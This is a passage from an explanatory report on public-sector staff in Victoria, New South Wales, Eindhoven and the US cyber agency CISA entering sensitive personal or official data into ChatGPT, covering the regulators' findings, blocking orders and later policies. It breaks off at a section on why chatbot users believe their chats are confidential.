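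The argument about time is not very strong, because a worker can replace a name with "Child A" and change it back in seconds, though removing every other identifying detail would take much longer. The colleagues' evidence is more direct, but it concerns demonstrations rather than this report, and OVIC seems to have relied on the department's interviews instead of questioning the colleagues itself. Overall, the evidence makes OVIC's conclusion more likely than the alternative, but far from certain.

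Even if the worker had removed the names, the family might still have been identifiable. Under Victorian law, information is personal if someone's identity is apparent or can reasonably be worked out. Working out who a text is about from the remaining details is called re-identification. Suppose a worker had written, "Girl, 4, now with her aunt in a small town after police charged both parents last Tuesday." A neighbour or local reporter might be able to identify the girl from that alone. OVIC found that the worker had entered names, so it did not have to decide whether the other details alone would have identified the family.

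### One hundred cases and nearly 900 staff

The department then asked senior child protection staff to review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. In 100 of them, the reviewers found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. The signs included inaccurate information, unusually positive descriptions and American phrasing, such as "musty odor" and "overflowing trash cans" in a description of a family home.

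The reviewers told OVIC that they often found it hard to tell whether ChatGPT had been used. The unit's casework had wider quality problems, so a strange passage could have come from ChatGPT or from poor practice, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same document. The true figure could also be higher, since a careful user would have edited out the signs. OVIC describes no comparison with a unit where nobody used ChatGPT, which would have shown how often the same signs appear without it.

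None of the worker's teammates admitted using ChatGPT. The 100 cases may therefore include many documents by the worker, some by colleagues who did not admit using it, and some false alarms. OVIC read documents from nine of the cases, which the department selected. It agreed with the department that none had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the original report. It also thought that whoever wrote them had probably entered personal information into ChatGPT, which would mean that OpenAI had received large amounts of highly sensitive material from other cases too.

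The department also checked its internet logs for July to December 2023 and found that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. Some may have looked once out of curiosity, and the count excludes use on personal phones.

In April 2024, the department's chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 employees to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten replied. The uses they mentioned included translation, looking for resources, study and writing documents. People who had pasted in case notes had an obvious reason not to answer, so the replies are little help in estimating how many had done so.

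### Why the department was responsible

The Information Privacy Principles in Victoria's Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014 bind public bodies. Principle 4.1 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information it holds from misuse, loss and unauthorised disclosure. Principle 3.1 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. OVIC found that the department had breached both.

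OVIC reasoned that entering personal information into the free version of ChatGPT discloses it because the department loses control over it. OpenAI receives the information and can decide what to do with it, such as training a model on it or sharing it with other companies. OVIC found a serious breach on the basis of this disclosure alone. It did not need to show that anyone at OpenAI had read the text or that the text had been passed on, and it reports no evidence of either. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to an organisational account, because the department would have agreed the terms.

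OVIC's decision depended little on where OpenAI is based, though OVIC repeatedly calls it an overseas company. By OVIC's reasoning under principle 4.1, a chatbot company in Melbourne with the same freedom to use the text would have posed much the same problem. OVIC noted that the worker's use of the chatbot might have breached a separate principle restricting the transfer of personal information outside Victoria, as well as the rules on collecting and using information, but it did not decide those questions.

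When the department told the mother, father and carer what had happened to their information, they variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed. The department could not tell them what OpenAI would do with it.

The department argued that the worker had broken several provisions of its policy on acceptable use of technology, but the legal test was whether the department itself had taken reasonable steps. OVIC judged this by the amount and sensitivity of the information in child protection files, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and whether the department could have foreseen the risk. The risk was foreseeable, because ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 and the department had briefed managers on the privacy risks of generative AI in May 2023, about four months before the worker wrote the report.

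### Guidance that few staff could have learned from

At the time of the incident, the department was relying on general rules. It pointed to its technology policy, online courses on privacy and security, its organisational values, the public service code of conduct and human rights legislation. OVIC did not think staff could work out from these whether or how they might use a new kind of tool. Only the three briefings in May 2023 had dealt with generative AI, and the department had left it to the managers who attended to pass the message on. OVIC found no specific rules on generative AI, no technical restrictions and no evidence of other training on it for ordinary staff.

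The department's guidance of 25 October 2023 was much better than the vague advice the negotiator P8's aid organisation had given its staff, because it specified what not to enter. The department told staff to assume that anything they typed into a public tool could become public, to keep out "any client or case information", and to avoid using such tools for child protection queries.

OVIC considered the content of the guidance broadly suitable, but criticised the department for also telling staff to do their own risk assessments, which weakened the firm rules. The guidance had no realistic examples of good or bad use, and OVIC found no evidence that anyone had trained staff to assess the risks.

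The department publicised the guidance in two newsletters and in emails from two senior officials to their own staff. It also held two lunchtime talks, attended by 550 and 500 people, but these were mostly about criminals using AI for phishing and impersonation. The first had only one bullet point on the risks and limitations of generative AI. The second covered the new rules, gave a real example of someone entering information they shouldn't have, and offered basic tips on ChatGPT's privacy settings.

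Later, the department began monitoring its logs for visits to AI tools and sending automatic reminders to staff who visited them, but it still could not check what they entered. It could also block websites, but OVIC found no evidence that it had blocked any AI tool. OVIC decided that even good written rules were not enough for child protection, because the department could not ensure that staff followed them or detect when they did not.

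This is more a judgement about risk than a finding that the guidance had failed. The worker wrote the report before the guidance came out, and the department's log figures combine the months before and after it, so the figures cannot show whether fewer people used ChatGPT after reading the guidance.

### The department's reply

In a letter of 18 September 2024, the department's head, Peta McCannon, accepted that it had breached both principles and should have done more. She agreed to carry out OVIC's order but disputed part of the account. She wrote that it was impossible to "definitively confirm" that the worker had ever entered personal information. She called the case an isolated incident and said that use of generative AI in the department was "not prolific".

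She was right that there was no definitive proof, but OVIC had claimed only that the worker had more likely than not entered personal information. The department's own investigation had also concluded that the worker did so. The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with the worker's admission about two court reports, even if the reviewers were wrong about many of the 100 cases.

McCannon also wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC rejected this in its final report because it had found such use in a child protection case before a court.

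### The order to block 15 tools

Rachel Dixon, then Victoria's Privacy and Data Protection Deputy Commissioner, issued a compliance notice on 3 September 2024, a binding order that it is a criminal offence to ignore. It required the department to tell child protection staff not to use online AI text tools for their official duties. OVIC later extended the deadline for telling them by a week, to 24 September.

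By 5 November 2024, the department also had to block child protection staff from using 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grammarly and QuillBot, and keep them blocked until 5 November 2026. It had to scan regularly for similar tools and block them. AI features built into common search engines were exempt. The order did not cover the department's other staff, although the nearly 900 people who had visited ChatGPT worked across the organisation.

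Dixon also required the department to stop child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that employers can add to their office software. This went beyond the problem of consumer accounts, since a tool under a better contract can still misdescribe a child's situation. McCannon accepted that even secure, approved tools carried that risk if staff did not check the results properly.

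The department could ask OVIC to lift any of the restrictions early if it had strong evidence that other safeguards would work. OVIC also acknowledged that the risks might change if AI models became better at understanding context. That would weaken the accuracy argument for blocking chatbots, but a more capable chatbot would still receive everything the worker typed.

The department had to report to OVIC every six months from March 2025 to September 2026 on how well the measures were working. The public has seen little of the results. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) repeats the findings and the order, but its account of compliance monitoring does not cover how the department carried out the order. In February 2025, OVIC replaced its statement on ChatGPT with guidance for all Victorian public bodies on publicly available AI tools, and issued separate guidance on tools that employers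 build into their own systems.

Orders like this one may become less common. In February 2026, the Information Commissioner, Sean Morrison, told a parliamentary hearing that OVIC was making more use of preliminary inquiries. He said a full investigation can take six months or a year, when all OVIC wants is for the agency to comply (Integrity and Oversight Committee, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies*, 2026).

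The notice required the department to block the tools until 5 November 2026. In August 2026, OVIC's web page on the case was still dated 24 September 2024 and mentioned no change to the order. It is unclear whether the department has since removed the blocks. However, Dixon set no end date for the instruction to child protection staff not to use the tools, and the privacy principles still apply, so being able to open ChatGPT on a work computer does not by itself give a child protection worker permission to paste in a case.

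## Bulk uploads of residents' files in New South Wales and Eindhoven

In Victoria, investigators had to infer what one worker had typed. In two later cases, computer monitoring revealed that government staff had uploaded whole files about residents. In March 2025, a temporary worker in neighbouring New South Wales uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet containing personal details of 2,031 people in a flood recovery programme. That autumn, employees of the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded many separate documents to public AI tools, including some from youth care. The authority responsible for the spreadsheet could eventually count the people in it, but Eindhoven could not count those in documents uploaded before the period it checked.

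### The flood programme's spreadsheet

iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that after severe floods in 2022, the government offered to buy flood-prone homes in northern New South Wales, help pay for rebuilding or make houses more resilient, for example by raising them. Information Age's *NSW flood victims suffer data leak* puts the funding for both this region and the state's Central West at A$920 million. The NSW Reconstruction Authority handled the applications.

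The authority could consider individual and exceptional circumstances, so some applicants supported their applications with details of disabilities and past illnesses. Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, said that case notes in the spreadsheet could include such details (Mumford, 2025, *Data breach analyses reveals no shared files*).

Clarke later described the upload at a parliamentary hearing, which a local news site covered in *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026). A contractor downloaded the file from Salesforce, the software that held the programme's records, and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, in breach of government IT policies. It is unclear what the contractor wanted ChatGPT to do with it. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's first public statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, dates the upload to between 12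 and 15 March 2025 and describes the file as an Excel spreadsheet with 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows.

The file contained names, contact details, home addresses, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances. It did not contain bank details or passport, tax, driver's licence or Medicare numbers, which would have made identity theft easier. The authority offered to pay for replacing any compromised identity documents, but this did not help people whose medical history was in the case notes.

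### Why people heard only in October

The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but the authority did not tell the public for almost seven months. Janelle Saffin, the minister responsible for the authority, said she was formally told on 7 July, at least 114 days after the upload. The authority announced the breach on 6 October, a public holiday in the state.

Part of the delay came from finding out what the contractor had uploaded. The contractor first handed over the wrong files, and the authority had to ask several times to get the right ones. It is unclear whether this was a mistake or an attempt to hide something. The authority also hired forensic analysts because the upload had gone through a personal account.

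Someone then had to work out whose information was in more than 12,000 rows. Case notes make this slow. An invented entry might read: "Rang Mr K. His wife is back in hospital, so he wants the buyback settled by June." A search of the name column would find Mr K. but miss the health information about his wife. The authority said it wanted to be sure it notified every affected person correctly.

These reasons explain why an exact list took months, but they don't fully explain why the authority waited to warn people. When it went public, it still had only an estimate of up to 3,000 people affected, and it planned to email everyone who had dealt with the programme anyway. It could have sent a similar warning in July. The need for an exact list explains even less of the 114-day delay in telling Saffin, since the authority could have told the minister about the upload without knowing whose details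 were in it.

An early warning would have worried thousands of flood survivors about a file that most of them might not have been in, and the authority could have told them little. Even so, Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025) explains that public bodies in New South Wales must notify affected people "as soon as practicable" if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Saffin told the hearing that she was not satisfied with how long notification had taken.

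### What the forensic analysis found

By 14 October, the analysts had reduced the estimate from up to 3,000 people to a final count of 2,031. If every row concerned one of those people, the file held about six rows per person. Clarke told the hearing that the file held "over 10,000 individual records", which listeners could easily mishear as 10,000 individuals, and Saffin corrected that impression.

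The authority found no evidence that the data were publicly available or that a third party had accessed them. It must have meant a third party other than OpenAI, because it also called ChatGPT an "unauthorised third-party AI platform". The upload disclosed the information to OpenAI, and nobody has found any exposure beyond the company. Much of the coverage did not make this distinction clear. iTnews and Information Age both wrote that people's data had been exposed, and Saffin spoke of files in the "so-called public domain".

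Cyber Security NSW, the state's cybersecurity agency, searched the internet and the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. These searches might well reveal that someone had published the spreadsheet, but not that someone had read it in the contractor's account. Clarke thought the data was unlikely to become public. That seems reasonable, since uploading a file to ChatGPT does not publish it, but months of searches that found nothing add only modest support for that view.

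The NSW Reconstruction Authority's published records do not show whether the file was deleted. On 26 March 2026, the authority published an entry in its register of breaches that gave the time the information was available as "Ongoing". Its main web page on the breach describes the monitoring but does not mention anyone deleting the file. If the contractor deleted the chat in 2025, OpenAI's normal 30-day limit for removing it has long passed, though a copy of the spreadsheet could remain in the account's file library.

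The register entry is also hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. The authority had called the risk of misuse low, yet it registered the upload as an "eligible data breach", the legal category for breaches likely to cause someone serious harm. The register is for cases in which an agency cannot practicably notify everyone directly, but Saffin had told the hearing a month earlier that everyone had been contacted. Some messages may not have reached people, or the authority may have been cautious.

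### The independent review

Janelle Saffin ordered an expert review when the breach became public (Saffin, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, 2025). The review was nearly finished when she spoke to the hearing in February 2026, and she promised to publish the findings. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's summary in *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the review found that governance, training and data security practices needed improvement. It called for "action-oriented policies", clearer decision-making structures and more regular checks of security controls.

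The summary is too general to show who delayed the news between March and July. The minister might have heard sooner if decision-making had been clearer, but the authority does not say so. It has since introduced its own data breach policy, added guidance on AI to its privacy plan, expanded mandatory training and set up a dedicated privacy function.

In October 2025, Clarke said that staff could no longer download this kind of information from Salesforce, and the authority later limited manual downloads in other core systems. These limits probably prevent more leaks than a rule about chatbots would, because a contractor who cannot export 12,000 rows cannot upload them to ChatGPT, email them home or lose them on a memory stick. The authority also blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools, but such a block usually works only on devices and networks that the employer controls. Neither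 measure stops someone from retyping a single case note into a chatbot on their phone.

Sonia Minutillo, the state's Privacy Commissioner, said that staff must never enter such information into public platforms and that agencies are responsible for making sure their contractors follow the rules. A temporary worker may have had less training than permanent staff, but nobody has shown that this caused the upload.

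### Eindhoven's many small uploads

The Eindhoven breach built up over time as employees uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools in their everyday work. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), a law firm's commentary, attributes the breach to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

Eindhoven found the uploads by checking the traffic leaving its network, and could identify documents that staff had sent. The Victorian department's logs showed only that someone had opened the ChatGPT website, not what they had entered. *Privacy and LLMs*, a blog post by Lintermans for a marketing company, reports that Eindhoven examined a sample of 30 days and that most of the files came from social services.

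Some reports put the number of files at 2,368, and others at more than 1,000 documents in a month. The figures are compatible but may count different things, such as all uploaded files and only those containing personal data. "More than 1,000 in 30 days" is therefore the safer figure.

The total number of uploads is unknown. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by autumn 2025, but a city can count past uploads only if its systems recorded them and it kept the records. Extrapolating from the monthly figure of 1,000 documents would be little better than guessing, because staff may have started uploading in large numbers only that summer. Westhoeve still described the scope and impact as unclear in February 2026.

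Eindhoven asked OpenAI to delete the files, but it is unclear whether OpenAI did. If employees had used personal accounts, the city was not OpenAI's customer and could not delete anything itself. It would have had to help OpenAI find the employees' conversations among those of hundreds of millions of users, or ask each employee to delete their own. Even if OpenAI confirmed the deletion, the city would have no way to check.

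According to Lintermans, Eindhoven blocked ChatGPT, let staff use Microsoft's Copilot instead and tightened its monitoring. The Victorian order was stricter because it also kept child protection workers from using Copilot.

The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already placed Eindhoven's mayor and aldermen under intensified supervision in March 2023. Its *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024) shows that it was still assessing their progress in October 2024. It was tracking five indicators, including how the city handled data breaches and how long it kept data. The supervision did not stop staff from uploading files, but it may have given the city more reason to look for such uploads.

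### One large file or many small ones

When staff make many small uploads, their employer is more likely to notice the habit but less likely to find every upload. Suppose a monitoring system has a 5% chance of catching any upload, whatever its size. A single spreadsheet would have a 95% chance of getting through. If staff uploaded 100 letters separately, the chance of all of them getting through would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The employer would almost certainly learn that staff were uploading letters, but on average it would catch only five of them.

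Real systems detect some uploads more easily than others. A file with 12,000 rows is more conspicuous than a two-page letter, which helps to explain how New South Wales could catch a single upload. Systems also tend to miss uploads of the same kind. For example, software that cannot read scanned documents could miss every scanned letter, and the employer would wrongly conclude that nobody uploads them.

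Counting the people affected by the upload of one large file is slow, but it can be completed. Once the New South Wales authority had the right spreadsheet, its analysts could go through every row and count 2,031 people. With scattered documents, someone has to open each one, identify the people in it and recognise when the same child appears in a letter, a care plan and a meeting note. The count still covers only people in the documents that the monitoring detected.

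Both kinds of count depend on good records. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026), an inspector describes an IT supplier that had too few logs to establish what attackers had stolen. The supplier relied on the attackers' account, and some of its customers wrongly assumed their employees' and clients' data were safe. The New South Wales authority was in a similar position while it waited for the contractor to provide the right file.

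The spreadsheet also made it easier to notify people, because it listed their contact details. A youth care document might name a child, two parents, a stepfather and a teacher, but give an address for only one of them. Writing to that address can also cause harm. If a girl told a youth worker something about her stepfather, he could find out that she had talked by reading a letter saying that "documents about your daughter's conversations" were uploaded. The city would need someone who knew the family to decide how to approach them.

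The Dutch regulator advises organisations to assume the worst when they cannot tell how large a cyberattack was. If Eindhoven applied that advice to its uploads, it would have to warn every family whose youth care file staff could have uploaded in the past three years. The warning would reach the affected families, but also many whose files never left the city's systems. New South Wales took a similar but milder approach when it emailed everyone who had dealt with the flood programme and sent separate notices to the 2,031 people affected.

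Getting the data back is also simpler with one file. The authority had to deal with one contractor and one ChatGPT account, and could in principle have watched the contractor delete the chat and the file. Eindhoven would have had to repeat this with every employee involved, including those who had left, and for uploads nobody remembered. Neither organisation could check what OpenAI had already done with the text.

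The harm to the people concerned depends less on the size of the upload than on the information it contains about them. One youth care report can contain more intimate information than 500 rows of flood applications. The number of rows or files is a better measure of how much work the organisation has to do.

### How often this happens

The Dutch regulator has warned about such uploads since at least August 2024. By then it had received reports of several leaks through chatbots, including one in which a family doctor's assistant entered patients' information into a program based on ChatGPT, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024). Rankiteo's *Municipality of Eindhoven*, a summary of press coverage, reports that the regulator recorded dozens of breaches linked to chatbots at work in 2025 and described a sharp increase.

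Dozens is a small number beside the 39,407 breaches of all kinds that organisations reported to the regulator for 2025. Even 99 chatbot cases would make up only 0.25% of them. The regulator's annual report sorts breaches as follows:

| Type of breach, Netherlands, 2025 | Reported |
|---|---|
| Letters | 25,189 |
| Email | 4,245 |
| Other | 4,074 |
| Cyberattacks | 2,428 |
| Data given to the wrong customer or put in the wrong file | 2,020 |
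| Data published by accident | 688 |
| Lost devices or papers | 419 |
| Wrong access settings | 344 |

Chatbot uploads have no category of their own and could be among the 4,074 under "other". The report's chapter on AI deals with criminals who use AI for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other information). The annual figures alone do not show that staff were sending files to chatbots.

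The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of uploads. A wrongly addressed letter often comes to light because the recipient can complain, but nobody outside the organisation sees a chatbot upload, so the employer has to look for it. Eindhoven checked its traffic and found more than 1,000 documents, while a city of the same size that never checked would have nothing to report. Some of the increase in 2025 may therefore reflect more checking by employers. A single report can also cover anything from one patient to a month of uploads by an entire city.

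Surveys could find uploads that employers miss if they asked about them specifically. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (October 2025) reported that 55% of Dutch municipal employees used AI tools at work, without formal guidelines or support. It also reported that 90% of municipalities were worried about data breaches or poor data security as a result. The first figure covers any AI tool and any task, and the second measures only worry, so neither shows how many employees enter case information.

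The same survey result can fit very different numbers of uploads. If a survey finds that 55% of a hypothetical city's 1,000 employees use AI, that makes 550 users. If one in ten of them uploads one case document a month, the city sends out 55 documents a month. If half of them upload one a week, it sends out about 1,200 a month, and only this second case would resemble what Eindhoven found.

A more useful survey would ask, "In the past month, have you typed or uploaded anything about an identifiable client into an AI account that your employer did not provide?" It would avoid asking whether people share "confidential" information, because employees disagree about what counts. The negotiator P4, who came to accept uploading ordinary transcripts, might honestly have answered no to that question. The survey would have to be anonymous and preferably run by someone other than the employer, since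 hardly anyone replied when the Victorian department asked its own staff.

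## The acting head of the US cyber defence agency

According to four anonymous officials, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. CISA, which defends US government networks, has confirmed that he used ChatGPT, but not that he uploaded the documents. Unlike the contractor in New South Wales, he had permission to use the tool. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", a label the US government puts on sensitive material not meant for the public.

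### What the officials said and what CISA confirmed

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had recently tightened its rules on chatbots. In *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce (2024), the head of the department's AI Corps, wrote that staff had been allowed to use ChatGPT and Claude since 2023, but only with publicly available information. In May 2025, DHS abruptly cut off all commercial AI tools because it suspected staff of misusing them with sensitive data, according to a Reuters report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Gottumukkala joined CISA the same month.

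Politico broke the story on 27 January 2026 in *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version of ChatGPT* (2026). Three of the four officials it cited said he had asked CISA's information office for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived, while the department was blocking it for other employees. All four said CISA's security sensors flagged his uploads in August, and one mentioned several warnings in the first week of that month alone. Two said senior DHS officials then led an internal review of whether the uploads had harmed government security.

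CISA's spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, replied that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". According to CISA, he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen received much the same statement for *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*, an article in the trade publication MeriTalk.

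The statement does not address the main allegation, because permission to use ChatGPT does not necessarily include permission to give it restricted documents. DHS had previously limited staff to public information, and the exception may well have carried the same limit, but nobody has published its terms. CISA also did not explain the "DHS controls", which could have been anything from a training opt-out to the sensors that reportedly raised the alarm.

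The dates also conflict. If Gottumukkala stopped in mid-July, the sensors should have had nothing new to flag in August. They may have processed older traffic late, or one side may have the dates wrong. The timing matters because the exception was temporary, and uploads in August could have come after it ended. CISA's network logs would probably show when the uploads happened.

The officials had reasons to be hostile. One told Politico that Gottumukkala had pressured CISA into letting him use ChatGPT and "then he abused it". The government had also put at least six career staff on leave after a lie-detector test that he reportedly failed, a description he disputes. But CISA's statement confirms the officials' account of the exception, so they evidently knew something about it. Their account of the uploads is believable, although all four could have got it from the same internal discussions.

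### Senator Grassley's eight questions

On 5 February 2026, Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala with eight questions and gave him two weeks to answer. Grassley (2026) asked whether Politico's account was accurate, why Gottumukkala had wanted ChatGPT and what guidance he had received about using it. He also requested copies of every uploaded document and the unredacted findings of the internal review.

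Another question was whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents and, if not, why. If Gottumukkala used an ordinary consumer account, he could have deleted the chats himself, but they could still be there if he didn't delete them.

Neither a reply to Grassley nor the review's findings appear to be public. On 26 February, a week after the senator's deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters, as a senior official confirmed to Axios in *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive lists the uploads among several controversies during his time in charge, including his efforts to remove CISA's chief information officer. A DHS official told the outlet he had done "a remarkable job". The move therefore does not show that the review found against him.

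If the officials' account is correct, the documents were disclosed to OpenAI, but nobody has established that they were exposed beyond the company. Politico wrote that OpenAI can use material from the public version of ChatGPT to help answer other people's prompts. For that to happen with these documents, OpenAI would have to train a model on them and the model would have to memorise them, and nothing public suggests that either happened.

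### What "for official use only" means

Information is classified when the government has formally judged that its release would damage national security. People need a security clearance to see it. The label "For official use only" (FOUO) covers less dangerous material. According to a guide for infrastructure companies distributed by the American Gas Association (2009), DHS used the label for unclassified information whose release could harm someone's privacy or welfare, a federal programme or other work in the national interest.

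Reading FOUO material requires a reason connected with a lawful government function, but not a clearance. Under the guide, readers must keep papers in a locked cabinet, drawer or office and shred them afterwards. They may not post the information on any public website or send it to a personal email account. The guide appeared 13 years before ChatGPT, but a consumer chatbot account resembles a personal email account in that an outside company holds the text under terms the individual accepted.

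The FOUO marking is a poor measure of how much harm a document could do. It can cover anything from a report on a building's weak points to information that someone could sell for profit. It does not guarantee secrecy either, because officials decide case by case whether to release FOUO documents that the public requests under freedom of information law. The marking on Gottumukkala's files therefore shows that they called for care, but a reader would need to see them to know whether a leak would matter.

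Contracting documents can be sensitive for commercial as well as security reasons. A bidder who learns what the government expects to pay can raise its price, and an intruder who sees a list of equipment may learn what protects a building. The Department of the Interior (2026) requires its staff to keep certain data, including procurement-sensitive material and personal information, out of AI tools on public networks.

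The government has been trying to retire the FOUO label for years. A 2008 presidential memorandum told agencies, which then had more than 100 markings and handling processes between them, to adopt a single term, "controlled unclassified information" (CUI). The federal rule, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), covers information that is not classified but needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The Coast Guard, which is also part of DHS, switched only in July 2026. Barido (2026), in *Coast Guard adopts ‘CUI’ framework to better protect sensitive information*, told its members to protect the material exactly as before and warned that unauthorised disclosure could bring criminal, civil or administrative penalties. Old files can keep their old label, so staff will have to recognise both labels for a long time.

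### How harmless facts add up

DHS also treated information as FOUO if it could be an "indicator" of the government's intentions, capabilities or operations. An indicator may look trivial until someone puts it beside other facts. Suppose that an official wants a timeline of upcoming work and uploads three documents, each containing one of these invented lines:

- **Contract list:** "Norbridge's contract to run alarms at our regional sites ends on 30 June."
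- **Equipment register:** "Elm Street: alarms run by Norbridge."
- **Delivery schedule:** "Calder installs new alarms at Elm Street on 8 July."

The first line gives a supplier and a date, the second a site and a supplier, and the third a site and a date. Together, they suggest that Elm Street will have no working alarm from 1 to 7 July. A burglar who saw only two of them would have to guess. Without the delivery schedule, for example, most people would assume that the new alarms start the day after the old ones stop.

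The conclusion could be wrong, because the agency may have extended the old contract or hired guards for the week, but a burglar would still know which week to watch the building.

A chatbot makes this kind of combination easier. The official asked for a timeline, and a good one would show the gap between 30 June and 8 July, perhaps with a note about it. Paper copies of the three documents might have stayed in different offices, but documents uploaded to a chatbot, even weeks apart, can end up in the same chat history, where anyone who gets into the account can read them together.

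Checking each document separately would not catch the problem, and an official in a hurry will not check every combination. Twenty documents make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three. The official also may not know which other facts are already public. For example, if Norbridge advertises Elm Street as a customer on its website, the burglar needs only two of the documents. A rule that keeps a whole category of documents out of consumer accounts, such as all unpublished contracts, is cruder but much easier to follow.

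There is no evidence that Gottumukkala's files contained a combination like this. They may have been routine paperwork that would have bored an adversary.

### Rank, expertise and exceptions

Gottumukkala was more of a general technology manager than a cybersecurity expert. He had been chief information officer of South Dakota, and according to Cybersecurity Dive, he had no experience leading cybersecurity work before he took charge of CISA. He should still have known the rules on sensitive documents, since Politico reports that all federal officials are trained to handle them. If the four officials are right, he put restricted files into ChatGPT despite that training and his years in technology.

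Gottumukkala's rank may have made the uploads easier. ChatGPT was blocked for most DHS staff, so they could not upload documents to it even if they forgot their training. He could ask for an exception, and an office in the agency he ran handled his request. Staff find it hard to refuse their own director or to give him a narrower permission than he wants. An official outside CISA would have been better placed to approve the request and set written limits on it, including which kinds of document it covered and when it ended.

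According to the officials, the sensors flagged even the director's uploads, and people above him at DHS took up the matter. The Victorian department's logs could not do as much. However, the sensors seem not to have blocked the uploads, so the review could only assess a disclosure that had already happened.

This case does not show whether senior people are more careless than their staff. Journalists had an obvious reason to write about the head of a cyber defence agency, whereas a junior contracts officer who uploaded the same files would probably have received a private warning. CISA says that other employees had exceptions too. Comparing their alerts with Gottumukkala's would help answer this, but CISA has not published any figures. Gottumukkala also asked for permission, which many people don't do before using a chatbot at work.

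### Current rules for military and police staff

The Coast Guard has one of the clearest rules on chatbots. In *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray (2025) told members to stop using commercial chatbots for work immediately and cancel any subscriptions. They could instead use three government tools, including DHSChat, the department's chatbot. DHSChat accepts FOUO documents, personal information and sensitive law enforcement material, so it could have taken the kind of file that Gottumukkala reportedly gave to ChatGPT. It is unclear whether he had access to DHSChat that summer.

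The US Marine Corps uses a different platform and has different rules about what users may enter. The Marine Corps order *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) allows Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service, on government equipment. They may enter controlled unclassified information, but not personal, health or classified information. A list of sailors' home addresses could therefore go into DHSChat but not GenAI.mil, even though both are secure government systems. The order does not mention consumer accounts by name. It moves general chatbot use to GenAI.mil but still allows other systems that meet the requirements for government use, which a personal ChatGPT account presumably would not.

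Product names can cause confusion here. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that GenAI.mil has since added a version called ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work. A Marine who hears that "ChatGPT is approved" could easily open the public version on a phone, so the instruction has to specify the account or web address as well as the brand.

Police forces have taken similar approaches. Greater Manchester Police, in England, prefers Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI models running on Microsoft's Azure service, because what staff enter stays within the force's network. A separate policy on ChatGPT and similar platforms is meant to stop police data from reaching them, deliberately or by accident. It still refers to Google Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, but it also covers similar tools. The policy that Surrey Police (2026) share with the neighbouring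 Sussex force also covers suppliers working on the forces' systems and data, so it would apply to temporary outsiders like the New South Wales contractor.

New Zealand Police approved their policy in March 2025. According to slides by Chen (2025), the force evaluates each tool separately, approves it only for a limited range of uses, and requires staff to complete online training before they get access.

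## Why users believe their chats are confidential

Few of the people in the cases so far have explained what they thought would happen to the text they entered. Researchers have asked ordinary chatbot users this question, mostly people who type in their own worries about health, money or relationships. Some wrongly believe that the law keeps their conversations confidential. Others doubt that their conversations are private but share the information anyway, because they have given up on privacy or want the help. Professionals may think in the same ways, although the confidential information they share is usually someone else's.

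### The Duke interviews

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues at Duke University interviewed 21 US adults in August and September 2024. All used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ChatGPT, for mental health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their advertisements to avoid attracting only people who already worried about it, and raised the subject only partway through each interview.

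Seven of the 21 people thought the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covered their chats. HIPAA restricts what certain health providers and their business partners may do with patients' information. The law does not cover most chatbot services. Seventeen people had only a vague idea of how the company stored or used what they typed, and one of them pictured everything going into "a big database". Thirteen had never read a privacy policy.

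Interviews with 21 people can show that a belief exists, but they are less reliable for estimating how common it is. Even in a random sample of such users, a result of 7 out of 21 would be consistent with a true share of about 15% to 57%. But the participants volunteered through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies and whose members tend to be young and comfortable with technology.

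Some interviewees may also have improvised their answers because they had never thought about the law before being asked. One man reasoned that the chatbot had a database of research, so it should also have the relevant procedures and laws, "like HIPAA". He seems to have assumed that a chatbot with information about a law is also bound by it.

### Rules borrowed from therapy

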